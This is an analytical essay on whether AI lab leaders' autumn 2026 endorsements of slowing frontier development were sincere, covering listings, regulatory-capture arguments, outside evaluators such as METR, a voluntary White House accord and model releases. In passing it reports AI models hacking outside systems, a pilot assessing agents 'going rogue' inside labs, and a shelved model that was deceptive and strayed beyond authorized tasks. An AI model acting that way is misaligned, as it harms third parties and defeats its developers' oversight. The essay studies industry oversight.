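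Altman had other reasons to delay OpenAI's listing. A prospectus would have had to describe the Hugging Face incident and its legal risks. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company facing that story might postpone its listing even if its chief executive had no wish to slow down. The delay probably cost OpenAI money, since Anthropic's listing in November was so lucrative, but we can't tell how much OpenAI could have raised.

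Anthropic did not delay its own listing. Karpf notes that it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive, Amodei, asked for a slowdown. The simple version of the investor pressure explanation predicts that a company about to sell shares will keep quiet about limits on its product, but Amodei called for them publicly. Investors still bought the shares. They may have expected any slowdown to bind Anthropic's rivals equally, or to have little effect.

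### Sacks, Tabarrok and the charge of regulatory capture

On the night of September 12, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop."

The economist Alex Tabarrok has argued that regulatory capture doesn't explain calls for a pause. A limit on frontier development falls hardest on the companies at the frontier and does little to a start-up two years behind. If anything, it gives the start-up time to catch up.

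Tabarrok's point is strong against the pacing step but weaker against the evaluators. Hosting a permanent team of outsiders is easy for a company of Anthropic's size but could be a burden for a new one, depending on where the threshold is. Leading companies could also profit from a slowdown without any regulatory capture. Training is their main expense, and if they all agreed to do less of it, they could sell their existing models for longer. Amodei told a conference on September 15 that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the value they could from existing AI, so developers would still have plenty to sell if they stopped building more capable models. Economists would call such an agreement a cartel, which is roughly why antitrust law is an obstacle.

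Sacks's test of sincerity is fair, but failing it wouldn't prove that a firm is seeking regulatory capture. A firm facing a collective action problem would also decline to slow down alone, and its appeal to the government would be honest.

### What the firms had done by early December

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators fairly quickly. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). An investment of $1 billion, spread evenly, would equal about one day of Anthropic's revenue a year at its third-quarter rate. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees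 have this access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR is the more convincing choice. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose by annoying an AI company. Anthropic also admitted there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

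On November 5 the new arrangement produced its first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

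This reason is sensible but awkward for the plan, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic is doing, and some of the details that would reassure it would also help it compete. The rival has to trust METR's summary instead, though METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

Altman had promised the same access at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether any outside team had started work there by early December. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the essay without making that promise for their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which outsiders assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

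All five firms and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Brockman attended the meeting for OpenAI and Pichai for Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The one-page accord asks companies to set up four layers of checks, among them review by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level. Trump called it "morally binding," but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

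Basu sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves." Those terms are much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's, and Zuckerberg signed without having to change his mind. Amodei called the accord "a start," while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If the signatories comply, the accord should change xAI the most, since xAI previously had the least outside scrutiny.

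There was less progress on coordination. The laboratories had listed antitrust in their third-quarter lobbying reports, but a voluntary accord can't change antitrust law, and Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) says this could change once Democrats take over both chambers in January, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. The White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step.

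Model releases did not obviously slow. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and the research group Epoch AI found that the model's score on an index of many benchmarks was above the earlier trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Hassabis no longer ran the laboratory by then, so his endorsement may never have been a promise about its release schedule.

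There was one clear exception. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

The autumn's model releases are weaker evidence against the firms than they appear. Companies had probably done much of the work on these models before the essay came out. Altman had also defined pacing as going slower than would otherwise be possible, so a company can speed up and still meet that definition. As a result, nobody outside a company can tell whether it is pacing unless evaluators see its plans.

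### Whether the endorsements cost anything

In his essay of November 30, Amodei added speed limits on self-improving AI to the rules he wanted in federal law. He also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay may have cost the company more than anything else it did after September. Its value as evidence depends on how long it lasted and whether it would have happened anyway, because large training runs are also delayed for ordinary technical reasons.

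Amodei claims that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a largely critical post, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the company sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost, but says it deeply disappoints him at other times. Although Amodei admits that being ahead speeds everyone up, he also thinks a leading company can pull the industry toward better practices, which gives him a reason to stay ahead. That belief may be right, but the motivated reasoning explanation predicts that the head of a leading company would hold it.

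| Firm | Response in September | What followed by early December | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed pacing; committed to evaluators alone | METR and Accenture as evaluators; a disclosed training delay | Moderate, if the delay was for safety |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and promised evaluators | Postponed its listing; shelved one model | Moderate, with mixed motives |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis endorsed the direction | Google signed the accord; four models in seven weeks | Little |
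| Meta | Zuckerberg refused to coordinate | Signed the accord | Little, but it had promised nothing |
| xAI | Musk agreed | Signed the accord | Little |

Executives gave up almost nothing by posting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a worried executive would have endorsed the essay that day with probability 0.9, and an unworried one, facing the same voters and legislators, with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an endorsement moves the odds that an executive is worried from even to 3 to 2. The probability that an unworried executive would endorse the essay was probably high, but it can't have been close to 1, because Zuckerberg's refusal shows that an executive could decline.

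OpenAI's shelved model is better evidence than Altman's post that the company believes its warnings, because OpenAI gave up a planned release that its rivals would have had to respond to. But a deceptive model that won't stay within its authorized tasks is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI would also hold it back if Zuckerberg's argument from demand is right. A company would give much stronger evidence of belief if it delayed a model that customers wanted and that had passed its tests, only because progress was too fast. Anthropic's training delay might turn out to be such a case, if its evaluators can say why it happened.
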